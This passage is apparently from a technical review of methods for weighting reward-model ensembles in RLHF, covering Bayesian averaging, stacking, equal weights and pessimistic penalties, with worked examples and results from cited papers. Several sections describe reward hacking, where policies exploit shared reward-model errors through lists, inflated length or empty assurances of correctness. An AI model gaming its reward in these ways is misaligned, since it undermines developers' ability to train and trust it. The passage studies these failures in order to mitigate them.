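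Yao and colleagues then gave the k-th model the first k variables, which made the 15th model the true one. Bayesian model averaging is best suited to this case, yet with large samples it was one of the few methods that failed to find the true model. Yao and colleagues attribute this failure to the priors they had placed on the coefficients.

Stacking does not always predict better than Bayesian model averaging. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026), stacking spread the weight over more models but only matched the held-out score of model averaging. Stacking can also be unstable when data are scarce, as Yao and colleagues found in their smallest samples.

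### How the evidence relates to cross-validation

The log evidence is itself a sum of held-out scores, as Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove. Let S(p) be a model's average log-probability for a held-out data point when p of the n points are held out, averaged over every possible choice of those p points. Then

log p(D | M) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

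This follows from the chain rule. The order of the data does not affect the total, so averaging over all orders leaves it unchanged. At step i of the chain, the model has learned from i − 1 points and the other n − i + 1 are still held out, so averaging that step over all orders gives S(n − i + 1).

S(1) is the leave-one-out score that pseudo-BMA uses, while S(n) uses no training data and so depends entirely on the prior. Fong and Holmes note that a tenth of the terms come from models trained on less than 5% of the data on average. The prior has the most influence on these terms.

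Fong and Holmes fit a constant, a line and a quadratic curve to 100 data points from a straight line. When the prior variance of the slope and curvature is 1, the line has the highest evidence and would get a weight of 0.77. When the variance is 10,000, the constant has the highest evidence and the line's weight falls to 0.12. Their remedy is to leave out the predictions made with the least training data. When they scored only predictions made after training on at least a tenth of the data, the line came first under both priors. Lotfi and colleagues use a similar score, the conditional marginal likelihood, for neural networks. Such scores reduce the influence of the prior, but weights based on them still concentrate on one model as data accumulate, because each model is scored separately.

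### A Bayesian justification for stacking

Stacking also has a justification within Bayesian decision theory, where the best choice, or "Bayes action", has the highest expected utility given the data. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, take the utility to be the log score of the mixture's next prediction. They prove that for any given weights, the average leave-one-out score approaches this expected utility as the data grow. Stacking is therefore asymptotically the Bayes action. The theorem assumes independent observations and models that each have a fixed number of parameters within a bounded range, densities that vary smoothly with the inputs, and log predictions that are not too extreme.

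The theorem covers M-complete problems, in which a true model exists but is not available. Le and Clarke define M-open problems more strictly than Yao and colleagues do, as those where nobody can conceive of a true model. The theorem does not apply to these problems because they have no distribution under which the scores could converge. Whether it covers reward models depends on whether annotators have stable probabilities of preferring one response to another. If they do, the problem is M-complete in Le and Clarke's sense, even though nobody can write those probabilities down.

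The assumption of a fixed number of parameters is also awkward for networks with millions of them. But developers with a large held-out set can rely on a simpler argument. For any fixed weights, the average score on independent held-out comparisons is an unbiased estimate of the score on new comparisons of the same kind. An ensemble of five has only four free weights, which can overfit thousands of comparisons only slightly, however large the networks are.

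Stacking also loses little if the Bayesian assumptions are right. Yao (2019) shows in *Bayesian Aggregation* that if future data follow the Bayesian average of the models, the weights that maximise the expected log score are the Bayesian weights.

### Stacking reward models

Leave-one-out prediction would require retraining each network once per comparison. Yao and colleagues avoid this by approximating the held-out probabilities from a single fit, but they found the approximation poor with fewer than five data points per parameter. Reward models usually have far fewer. Developers can instead use the version of stacking that Vassend describes, which holds out the data in a few large parts, or folds:

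1. Divide the prompts into five folds, keeping all comparisons for the same prompt together.
2. For each fold, train every member of the ensemble on the other four.
3. For each comparison i in the held-out fold, record p_ki = σ(r_k(x_i, y_i⁺) − r_k(x_i, y_i⁻)), the probability member k gives to the annotator's choice.
4. After doing this for all five folds, find the weights that maximise Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p_ki.
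5. Retrain each member on all the data and combine them with these weights.

Splitting by prompt matters because the policy will face new prompts. Yao recommends leaving out whole groups when the aim is to predict new groups. If comparisons for one prompt appeared in both the training and held-out data, a member could score well by memorising which responses annotators had preferred.

Step 4 is a convex optimisation problem, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. A simple way to solve it is to start from equal weights and repeatedly replace each w_k with the average over comparisons of w_k p_ki / Σ_j w_j p_ji, which is member k's share of the mixture's probability. Most of the computation is in training, since five folds and a final fit require six runs per member. A developer with plenty of data could use a single held-out set and train each member once.

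Stacking works for more kinds of ensemble than evidence weighting does. It can give different weights to networks that differ only in their random seed, and to reward models trained on different data, provided that none of them was trained on the held-out comparisons.

One difficulty is that stacking evaluates a mixture of the models' probabilities, whereas a policy usually optimises an average of their scores. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, show that when models make clearly different predictions, each one's stacking weight is roughly the share of data points that it predicts best. How badly it predicts the rest hardly affects its weight, because the other models keep the mixture's probability from falling too low. For example, if model A has a weight of 0.7 and gives the annotators' choice almost no chance, while model B has a weight of 0.3 and gives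 it 0.8, the mixture still gives it about 0.24. In an average of scores, by contrast, one very confident model can outweigh the others, and a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

Developers can avoid the mismatch by fitting the weights to the averaged score itself. They maximise Σ_i log σ(Σ_k w_k d_ki), where d_ki is member k's score for the preferred response in held-out comparison i minus its score for the other response. This is logistic regression, which Vassend lists among the usual ways to combine models in machine learning. It penalises large errors heavily, but only those that occur in the held-out comparisons. In the example with accuracy and tone, it lowers A's weight from 0.70 to 0.57.

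### Held-out comparisons and optimised responses

The main objection to stacking reward models is that held-out comparisons normally come from the same source as the training comparisons. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in both. If a reward model overrates repetitive text and no held-out comparison contains any, the error does not affect the model's weight.

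Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs "covariate shift". The standard correction weights each held-out data point by its probability in use divided by its probability in the sample. Yao, Pirš and colleagues warn that this can make the estimates very noisy, and optimisation makes the problem severe. For a response selected by best-of-n, the weight is n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of the policy's responses that score lower. Reweighting one response in each comparison this way divides the effective number of comparisons by n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. A held-out set of 10,000 comparisons is then equivalent to about 1,200 at n = 16 and fewer than two at n = 12,500.

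Developers would do better to choose a held-out set that resembles deployment. They could optimise a policy against the current ensemble, ask annotators to compare the policy's responses, and fit the weights to those comparisons. Fitting a few weights should take far fewer labels than retraining the reward models. But the reweighted score would have different errors for a policy to exploit, so developers might have to repeat the process several times.

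If developers have no new labels, they could hold out a whole category of data, an approach Yao, Pirš and colleagues suggest for predictions in new areas. For example, they could train every member without the longest responses and test it on those. This measures how well the members extrapolate, but only in directions the developers thought to test.

Another answer is to let the weights vary with the input, as Yao, Pirš and colleagues do in hierarchical stacking. Each category of input has its own weights, and a prior pulls them towards a shared average, most strongly where data are scarce. In the example, giving all the weight to A on accuracy and to B on tone would raise the log score from −41.1 to −15.2.

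Yao, Pirš and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells, predicting which ones would switch to a neighbour's well. They combined five logistic regressions using 2,000 households and tested the result on the other 1,020, averaging over 50 random splits. Hierarchical stacking had a better log score and better calibration than ordinary stacking. It also did better on the 10 to 200 households that each method predicted worst, which is encouraging for reward models, where rare, large errors matter.

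For reward models, weights that depend only on the prompt would be safer. If the weights also depended on the response, a policy could learn to produce responses that shift weight towards a member that scores leniently. The arbitrary zero point of each member's scores would also affect how responses are ranked, as it does when developers take the minimum score.

Yao, Pirš and colleagues say that hierarchical stacking needs no correction for covariate shift if every kind of input that occurs in use is also possible in the training data, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A change in the mix of prompts can meet both conditions. Over-optimisation often breaks the first condition in practice, because the policy produces kinds of response that no annotator has compared.

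## The case for equal weights

Developers have to estimate evidence weights and stacking weights from data, but they can avoid this by giving each of K reward models a weight of 1/K. The argument for equal weights is that an ensemble helps because its members make different mistakes, so the exact weights matter little. Bayesian weighting can also produce equal weights, since reward models that differ only in their random seed have the same evidence.

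### How averaging removes independent errors

Suppose each reward model's score is the gold reward plus two errors. The first error is shared by all the models, and the second is independent for each model, with mean zero and variance s². A weighted average keeps all of the shared error because the weights add up to one. The variance of the independent part becomes s² Σ w_k², which is smallest when the weights are equal. With five equally weighted models, it is s²/5.

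To see what this is worth in best-of-n sampling, assume that there is no shared error, and that gold rewards and independent errors are normally distributed with the same variance. The combined score of the selected response is then proportional to √(1 + Σ w_k²), and on average a fraction 1/(1 + Σ w_k²) of that score is gold reward. Selection therefore achieves 1/√(1 + Σ w_k²) of the improvement that a perfect reward model would. For three reward models:

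| Weights | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 70.7% |
| 0.800, 0.197, 0.003 | 77.2% |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 86.2% |
| 1/3 each | 86.6% |

Moderately unequal weights keep almost all of the ensemble's benefit. The weights in the second row, which are the evidence weights from the earlier example with 90,000 comparisons, lose more than half of it. The first two models in that example predicted the comparisons almost equally well, so there was little reason to treat one as much better than the other.

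The calculation favours equal weights because it assumes that the members are equally accurate. If one of the three has twice the error variance of the others, the best weights leave a variance of 0.40s², only slightly below the 0.44s² left by equal weights. But if it has ten times the variance, equal weights leave 1.33s², which is worse than using one of the good models alone, so equal weighting only makes sense after developers have removed the bad models.

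Adding models to the ensemble has diminishing returns. With equal weights, five models achieve 91% of the possible improvement and ten achieve 95%. If the models share half of their error variance, no number of them can achieve more than 82%.

### Convergence as the ensemble grows

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for policies that maximise reward with a KL penalty. They treat the reward models as independent draws from a distribution, such as repeated training runs. Let R_K be the plain average of K reward models, r̄ the average over all possible draws, and r* the gold reward. Let π(r) be the policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised problem for reward r, where each nat of KL costs β. If all the rewards are bounded, then as K grows

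E_π(R_K)[r*] → E_π(r̄)[r*],

and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/√K. If the reward models are unbiased, so that r̄ = r*, the policy's gold reward converges to what it would have achieved by optimising the gold reward itself. If they share a bias, it converges to the gold reward of a policy optimised against the biased average.

The proof has two steps. The first bounds the effect of swapping one reward function, r, for another, s. The gold rewards of the two resulting policies differ by at most

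C · SD(r*) · RMS(r − s),

where SD is the standard deviation, RMS is the root-mean-square difference, and both are taken over the starting policy's responses. The second step uses the fact that the RMS difference between R_K and r̄ shrinks like 1/√K, as it does for any average of independent draws. Quadrupling the size of the ensemble therefore halves the bound.

The theorem is of little use for ensembles of a practical size, because C can be very large. In the worst case it is exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score. If B is 5 and β is 1, C is about 22,000. Real ensembles may converge much faster than the bound, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles.

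Unbiased reward models are also hard to obtain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that models fine-tuned from the same base model may have correlated errors. They add that Bradley-Terry training does not stop scores from drifting far from the gold reward, since a comparison shows which response is better but not by how much.

Which errors are shared depends on what varies between the draws. If the reward models differ only in their fine-tuning seed, r̄ contains every error that comes from the base model or the training data. Using different base models makes some of those errors independent, so averaging can reduce them.

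### Making the members different

The experiments in *Helping or Herding?* support this. Researchers at Google pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models of each size for each task. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, the accuracies of the 25 models had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point at every size. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

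The researchers averaged five reward models at a time and used each ensemble for best-of-n sampling. At the largest size, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the members' errors. With the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, ensembles with different pretraining seeds still did better on summaries than those that differed only in fine-tuning seeds. On a dialogue task, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat a single model.

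Pretraining several networks takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for sources of diversity that need less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, built three-member ensembles on one shared network. In one version each member had its own final layer, and in another it also had its own LoRA adapter. With plain averaging, both versions produced better policies than a single reward model in GPT-4's evaluation. On a benchmark of two-turn conversations, policies trained with separate adapters scored 4.35 and those trained with only separate final layers scored 4.20. With standard errors of 0.12 and 0.10, the difference is only weak evidence that the extra diversity helped.

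Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, apply equal weights to the networks' parameters instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained network, varying the data order, learning rate and other settings, and then average each parameter across the models. The resulting single network needs no more compute to run than one member. This averaging would not work on unrelated networks, but networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough for it to work.

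In summarisation experiments, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models delayed over-optimisation but did not improve the best policy. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the last four models were less accurate, which again suggests that developers should choose models carefully before weighting them equally.

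In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues show that averaging parameters also suppresses features that only some training runs learn. If a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, averaging the scores keeps it at strength p, while averaging the parameters keeps it at p². A quirk learned by a fifth of the runs falls to 0.04 of its full strength instead of 0.2. But a feature that every run learns keeps its full strength under both methods, so Ramé and colleagues warn that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will too. Parameter averaging also cannot combine models with different pretraining seeds, which were the more effective source of diversity in the T5 experiments.

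### Comparisons of weighting rules

Few experiments compare equal weights directly with weights based on performance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, did so for reward models that judge responses to images and text. They trained two models on the same data, one built on Qwen2.5-VL and the other on InternVL3, and computed weights from 1,000 comparisons sampled from the training datasets. One rule used each model's accuracy on this sample. The other used its "confidence", meaning the average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The table shows the percentage of benchmark comparisons on which each model or ensemble agreed with the correct label:

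| Reward model or rule | Multimodal average | Text-only average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B alone | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3 8B alone | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Accuracy weights | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Confidence weights | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Plain average | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Plain average with Qwen3 8B added | 82.6 | 82.7 |

The plain average beat both sets of weights on both kinds of benchmark, although InternVL3 alone was slightly better on text. Adding a third model, trained only on text, raised the text score by 2 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the ensemble's diversity, but the new model may simply have been good at judging text.

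Accuracy weights scored 3.1 points lower than the plain average on text, which is puzzling. Two models with accuracies of 80% and 90% would get weights of 0.47 and 0.53, so close to equal that they should rarely change which response wins. The normalisation method may have exaggerated the difference between the models, in which case the experiment is a poor test of mild weighting.

Confidence weights are more clearly flawed because they count the spread of a model's scores twice. A model whose score gaps are twice as wide as another's already has twice the influence in a plain average, and weighting it by gap size raises that to four times.

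All these results measure accuracy on fixed comparisons, not what happens when a policy is optimised against the ensemble. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning, but they used a single reward model to save computation.

In experiments on filling in missing parts of images, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (*Follow-Your-Preference++*, 2026) found that weights did matter. A model generated 16 candidates for each image, and nine public reward models ranked them. The candidates with the best and worst average ranks became a training pair. Averaging ranks rather than scores gives each reward model the same influence, however widely its scores are spread. Yuan and colleagues then trained the image model to favour the better candidate in each pair.

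They tried this with two image models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and had GPT-4 rate the results out of 100. To set unequal weights, they trained a separate image model with each reward model alone and used GPT-4's rating of the result as that reward model's weight. A second version passed these weights through a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. They also tried removing VQAScore, which they considered the weakest reward model.

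| Method | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Equal weights | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Weights proportional to ratings | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| Softmax weights | 83.1 | 88.1 |
| Equal weights without VQAScore | 83.7 | 89.0 |

The equal-weight models' ratings had standard deviations of 0.9 for BrushNet and 0.3 for FLUX.1 Fill. The improvements for BrushNet are therefore within the noise, but the 1.6-point gain from proportional weights for FLUX.1 Fill is not.

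However, it is hard to see how the weights could have caused that gain. GPT-4's ratings for the nine reward models with FLUX.1 Fill ranged only from 83.9 to 84.7 on the main benchmark. Weights proportional to these ratings would all lie between 0.1107 and 0.1118, whereas equal weights are 0.1111. With nine equally weighted reward models, the average ranks of two candidates either tie or differ by at least 1/9 (about 0.11). Weighting by rating could change that difference by at most about 0.04, so it could break ties but never reverse an order. Either tie-breaking had a surprisingly large effect, or the gain came from something else, such as variation between training runs.

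GPT-4 both set the weights and graded the results, so any bias in its ratings could favour the weighted ensemble. For each image model, eight of the nine reward models also gave higher scores to the version with proportional weights, but these same reward models had chosen the training pairs. Yuan and colleagues themselves warn that such simple weighting schemes may worsen reward hacking.

Removing VQAScore is a much larger change, because it reduces one weight from a ninth to zero. Removing it raised FLUX.1 Fill's rating by 1.4 points, which is better evidence that a weak member can hurt an equally weighted ensemble.

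Yuan and colleagues also used weights to counter biases that the reward models had in common, which a new training method had amplified. They gave more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, which mainly measure how well an image matches its description, because these two lacked the others' biases. They had earlier judged both to be unreliable evaluators, so the higher weights did not reflect greater accuracy. The resulting image models were rated 83.7 and 88.5, but the training method had changed too, so these ratings do not isolate the effect of the weights.

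### Errors that every member makes

Averaging reward models works well when they have opposite biases. Of the reward models that Yuan and colleagues used, HPSv2 favours bright, vivid images, while PickScore favours dim, muted ones. GPT-4 rated the colours of BrushNet's images at 81.3 after training with HPSv2 alone, 70.6 after training with PickScore alone, and 78.5 after training with the equally weighted ensemble.

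No choice of weights can help when all the members are biased in the same direction. Several such biases appeared in the T5 experiments, even among reward models with different pretraining seeds. After reinforcement learning against an averaged ensemble, about half of the policy's responses in the dialogue task were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the policy took this preference much further than anything in the data. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

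Policies trained against individual ensemble members developed the same behaviours. The researchers suggest that reward models tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can all err in the same direction on responses far from the training data. Their conclusions about ensembles were therefore more pessimistic than those of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which had relied on synthetic labels.

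Even reward models from different developers can share a weakness. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. They showed each solution to an evaluator model and asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the Qwen3 model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

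Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral NeMo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The collapse is more striking because a single low probability sharply lowers an average of log-probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. The policy still found wrong solutions to which most of the evaluators gave a high probability of "Yes".

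These evaluators were general language models answering a question, not reward models trained on human comparisons, so the result may not carry over exactly. A small amount of reliable information helped more than the extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy remained stable during long training, and at 1% it declined slightly.

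## The case for caution instead of averaging

If one reward model badly overrates a response, a weighted average guards against the error only when that model has a low weight. Cautious methods instead lower the score of any response on which the reward models disagree, so developers do not need to know which model is wrong.

### Two cautious rules

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and colleagues, compares a plain average of K reward models with two cautious rules. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score:

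r_min(x,y) = min_k r_k(x,y).

The other rule subtracts a disagreement penalty from the average:

r_pen(x,y) = m(x,y) − c · v(x,y),

where m is the mean of the K scores, v is their variance, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

In an earlier example, two models scored a string of repetitions at 1 and 9, giving it a higher plain average than a sensible response that both scored at 4. The worst-case rule gives the repetitions only 1 point, so the sensible response ranks higher. The repetitions' scores have a variance of 16, so the disagreement penalty also puts the sensible response ahead if c is above 1/16. Both rules work whichever model is at fault.

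If at least one model does not overrate a given response, the lowest score any model gives it cannot exceed its true reward. Coste and colleagues conclude that optimising this worst-case score will then not cause over-optimisation. But the condition only guarantees that the true reward is at least as high as the worst-case score, so the true reward could still fall from 5 to 3 while the worst-case score rises from 1 to 2.

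The arbitrary zero point of each model's scores affects both rules. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this problem while extending the worst-case rule to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each policy in the ensemble implies a reward for a response, equal to β times the log-ratio of the response's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting policy. The method subtracts from each implied reward its average over responses to the same prompt in data that the policy did not train on, then takes the minimum across the ensemble.

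### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Ensembles usually had five proxies that differed only in their random seed. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, so the researchers ran the experiments with clean labels and again with a quarter of the labels flipped.

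In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies reached final gold scores about 30% higher than single proxies did with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones, though the abstract gives the largest gain as 70%. These percentages depend on where the gold score has its zero, so the shape of the curves is more informative. With clean labels, none of the three rules led to over-optimisation. With noisy labels, only the plain average did. Much of the benefit therefore came from having several models, and caution mattered most when the labels were unreliable.

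In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and its policy performed much worse as a result.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the plain average, but only by about 20% with a disagreement penalty of c = 0.1. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which a policy trained on the average drifts towards responses that only some of the models overrate, and the penalty discourages this. The exact value of c mattered little, but ensembles of four or five models did noticeably better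 than ensembles of three.

The models were small even for 2023, and a disagreement penalty cannot detect an error that all the reward models share.

### What probability theory says about uncertain rewards

The disagreement penalty is a heuristic, and Coste and colleagues chose its strength by experiment. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, try to derive the penalty. They treat the reward r for a response y to a prompt x as a probability distribution, p(r | x,y), and ask what single number a policy should optimise.

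The simplest way to handle an uncertain reward r is to use its mean, μ. The usual objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, is linear in the reward, so averaging over the uncertainty only replaces r with μ. An uncertain reward with mean μ therefore counts the same as a certain reward of μ. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) show this for a common training algorithm in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Averaging the algorithm's updates over a Laplace posterior for the reward model's last layer gives the ordinary update, with no penalty for uncertainty.

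Hahami and colleagues get a different answer from "control as inference", which recasts the choice of a response as a problem in probability. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Introduce a yes-or-no variable O, meaning that the response is "optimal", and assume that P(O = 1 | r) = exp(r/β). For this to be a probability, they shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero.
2. Average over the uncertain reward, which gives P(O = 1 | x,y) = E[exp(r/β)].
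3. Apply Bayes' rule with the starting policy π_ref as the prior. The resulting policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · E[exp(r/β)].
4. Compare this with the standard solution, π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β). The number that takes the place of r is β log E[exp(r/β)].

This number equals the mean when the reward is certain and exceeds it otherwise. Suppose the repetitions are equally likely to be worth 1 point or 9. The mean is 5, but at β = 1 the formula gives 8.31, so training would push a policy towards responses that the reward models disagree about.

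The optimism comes from the assumption in step 1 that the probability of being optimal grows exponentially with the reward. At β = 1, a reward of 9 makes a response about 3,000 times as likely to be optimal as a reward of 1 does, so the average in step 2 depends mostly on the better possibility. The assumption is appealing because it reproduces the standard policy when the reward is known, but Bayes' rule does not require it.

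To get a cautious answer, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The value of a response is then

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The adversary's best choice makes Q(r) proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Let C = E[exp(−r/β)], averaged over p. The log-ratio of Q to p is then −r/β − log C, so the divergence is −E_Q[r]/β − log C. Substituting this into the formula cancels the two reward terms and leaves

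−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

At β = 1, the adversary shifts the odds that the repetitions earn 1 point rather than 9 from even to about 3,000 to 1, and their value falls to 1.69.

The other rules are limits or approximations of this formula. As β grows, pessimism becomes too expensive for the adversary and the value approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the reward has a normal distribution with variance σ², the value is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the disagreement penalty with c = 1/(2β). For other distributions this is only an approximation, and it can be a poor one. For the repetitions, the two formulas give:

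| β | Exact cautious value | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 10 | 4.22 | 4.20 |
| 1 | 1.69 | −3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | −75.00 |

At low β, the approximation falls far below 1, the lowest score either model gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five reward models.

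Their formula for c also looks far too cautious for ordinary training. For the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked well in the 2023 experiments, it gives c = 50, 500 times the value of 0.1 that kept the variance under control there. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary only for simplicity, and note that the two can differ. But if developers can set them separately, they are again choosing c themselves. The paper reports no experiments that would settle the matter.

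Bayesian reasoning does not by itself imply caution. For the same uncertain reward, taking the expectation is neutral, control as inference is optimistic, and only imagining an adversary produces a penalty. The reason to imagine an adversary is that the distribution p may be wrong.

### Uncertainty within a single reward model

Yang and colleagues penalise a different kind of uncertainty, which does not require an ensemble. Their Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian posterior for the reward model's LoRA parameters, and hence a variance for every score:

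Λ(x,y) = gᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters. H is the curvature from the comparisons and λ the prior precision, as in the formula for the evidence. The variance is large when a score depends on parameters that the comparisons did not pin down. Yang and colleagues subtract either c · Λ or c · √Λ from the score.

They tested both penalties in their best-of-n experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Both considerably improved the single proxy's gold score, which otherwise fell at high KL. The two performed about equally well, though the variance penalty perhaps did slightly better at lower KL.

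An ensemble with no penalty also did much better than the single proxy, and an ensemble with the Laplace penalty did better still. This suggests that caution can improve on equal weighting alone. Yang and colleagues report that their method reached the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

For an ensemble, the method subtracts c · Σ_k Λ_k / K², which is c times the variance of the average score if the members' errors are independent. This penalty includes each model's uncertainty about its own score but leaves out disagreement between the models. If one model scores a response 1 and another scores it 9, both with low uncertainty, the penalty is small. A developer could reasonably add a penalty for disagreement. The independence assumption is doubtful, since the models share a base network.

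### Using posterior probabilities to choose a worst case

An agent can also use posterior probabilities to choose which models are plausible enough to include in a worst-case rule. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a list of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions. The agent updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a chosen threshold γ, such as 95%. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

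Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can let a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. It defers when the mentor's policy might earn much more than the agent's worst-case estimate, or when that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take an event E, and imagine a copy of the true world-model that differs in one respect: once E happens, all later rewards are zero. Until then the copy predicts everything as well as the truth, so no evidence can count against it, and its posterior probability remains a fixed fraction of the truth's. If γ is high enough, the copy is always among the models that the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses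 another action or defers to the mentor. Let w_E be the copy's prior probability. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − γ)/w_E.

If w_E is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires γ = 0.99995. The theorem covers any event that is computationally simple enough for the list to include its copy, even if the developers never thought of it. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple model classes.

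A similar argument for reward models would need a model that agrees with the truth on every kind of response annotators have compared, but gives the lowest possible score to unfamiliar kinds. The comparisons could never count against such a model. Five networks fine-tuned in the usual way are unlikely to include one, so taking the lowest score from the most probable networks would not provide the same protection.

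Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the posterior to bound the probability that an action causes harm. They look for a cautious but plausible theory, defined as the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
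|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

Theory 2 has the highest product, so the estimated bound is 0.20, compared with a Bayesian average of 0.116. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations from one fixed distribution, the true probability of harm does not exceed the cautious theory's prediction. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

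An agent's actions change the data it sees, so its observations may not be independent. Another proven bound covers this case. It is the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in a plausible set. A theory is in the set if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With α = 0.2, the set in the example contains theories 1 and 2, and the bound is 0.20. With α = 0.05, it contains all three, and the bound is 0.50. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

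The guarantees in both papers apply only if the true model is among the candidates and has a positive prior probability. A set of candidate reward models almost certainly doesn't include the true one, which statisticians call the M-open case.

### How concentrated weights disable caution

Developers might hope to combine the two approaches by using evidence weights for the average and a penalty for disagreement. But if the penalty uses the same weights, it can almost disappear. Suppose three reward models score a response at 9, 2 and 5. The table compares equal weights with weights of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001:

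| Quantity | Equal weights | Concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3 | 8.99 |
| Variance | 8.2 | 0.065 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.2 | 8.96 |
| Hahami and colleagues' cautious value at β = 1 | 3.0 | 8.23 |
| Worst of the models covering 95% of the probability | 2 | 9 |
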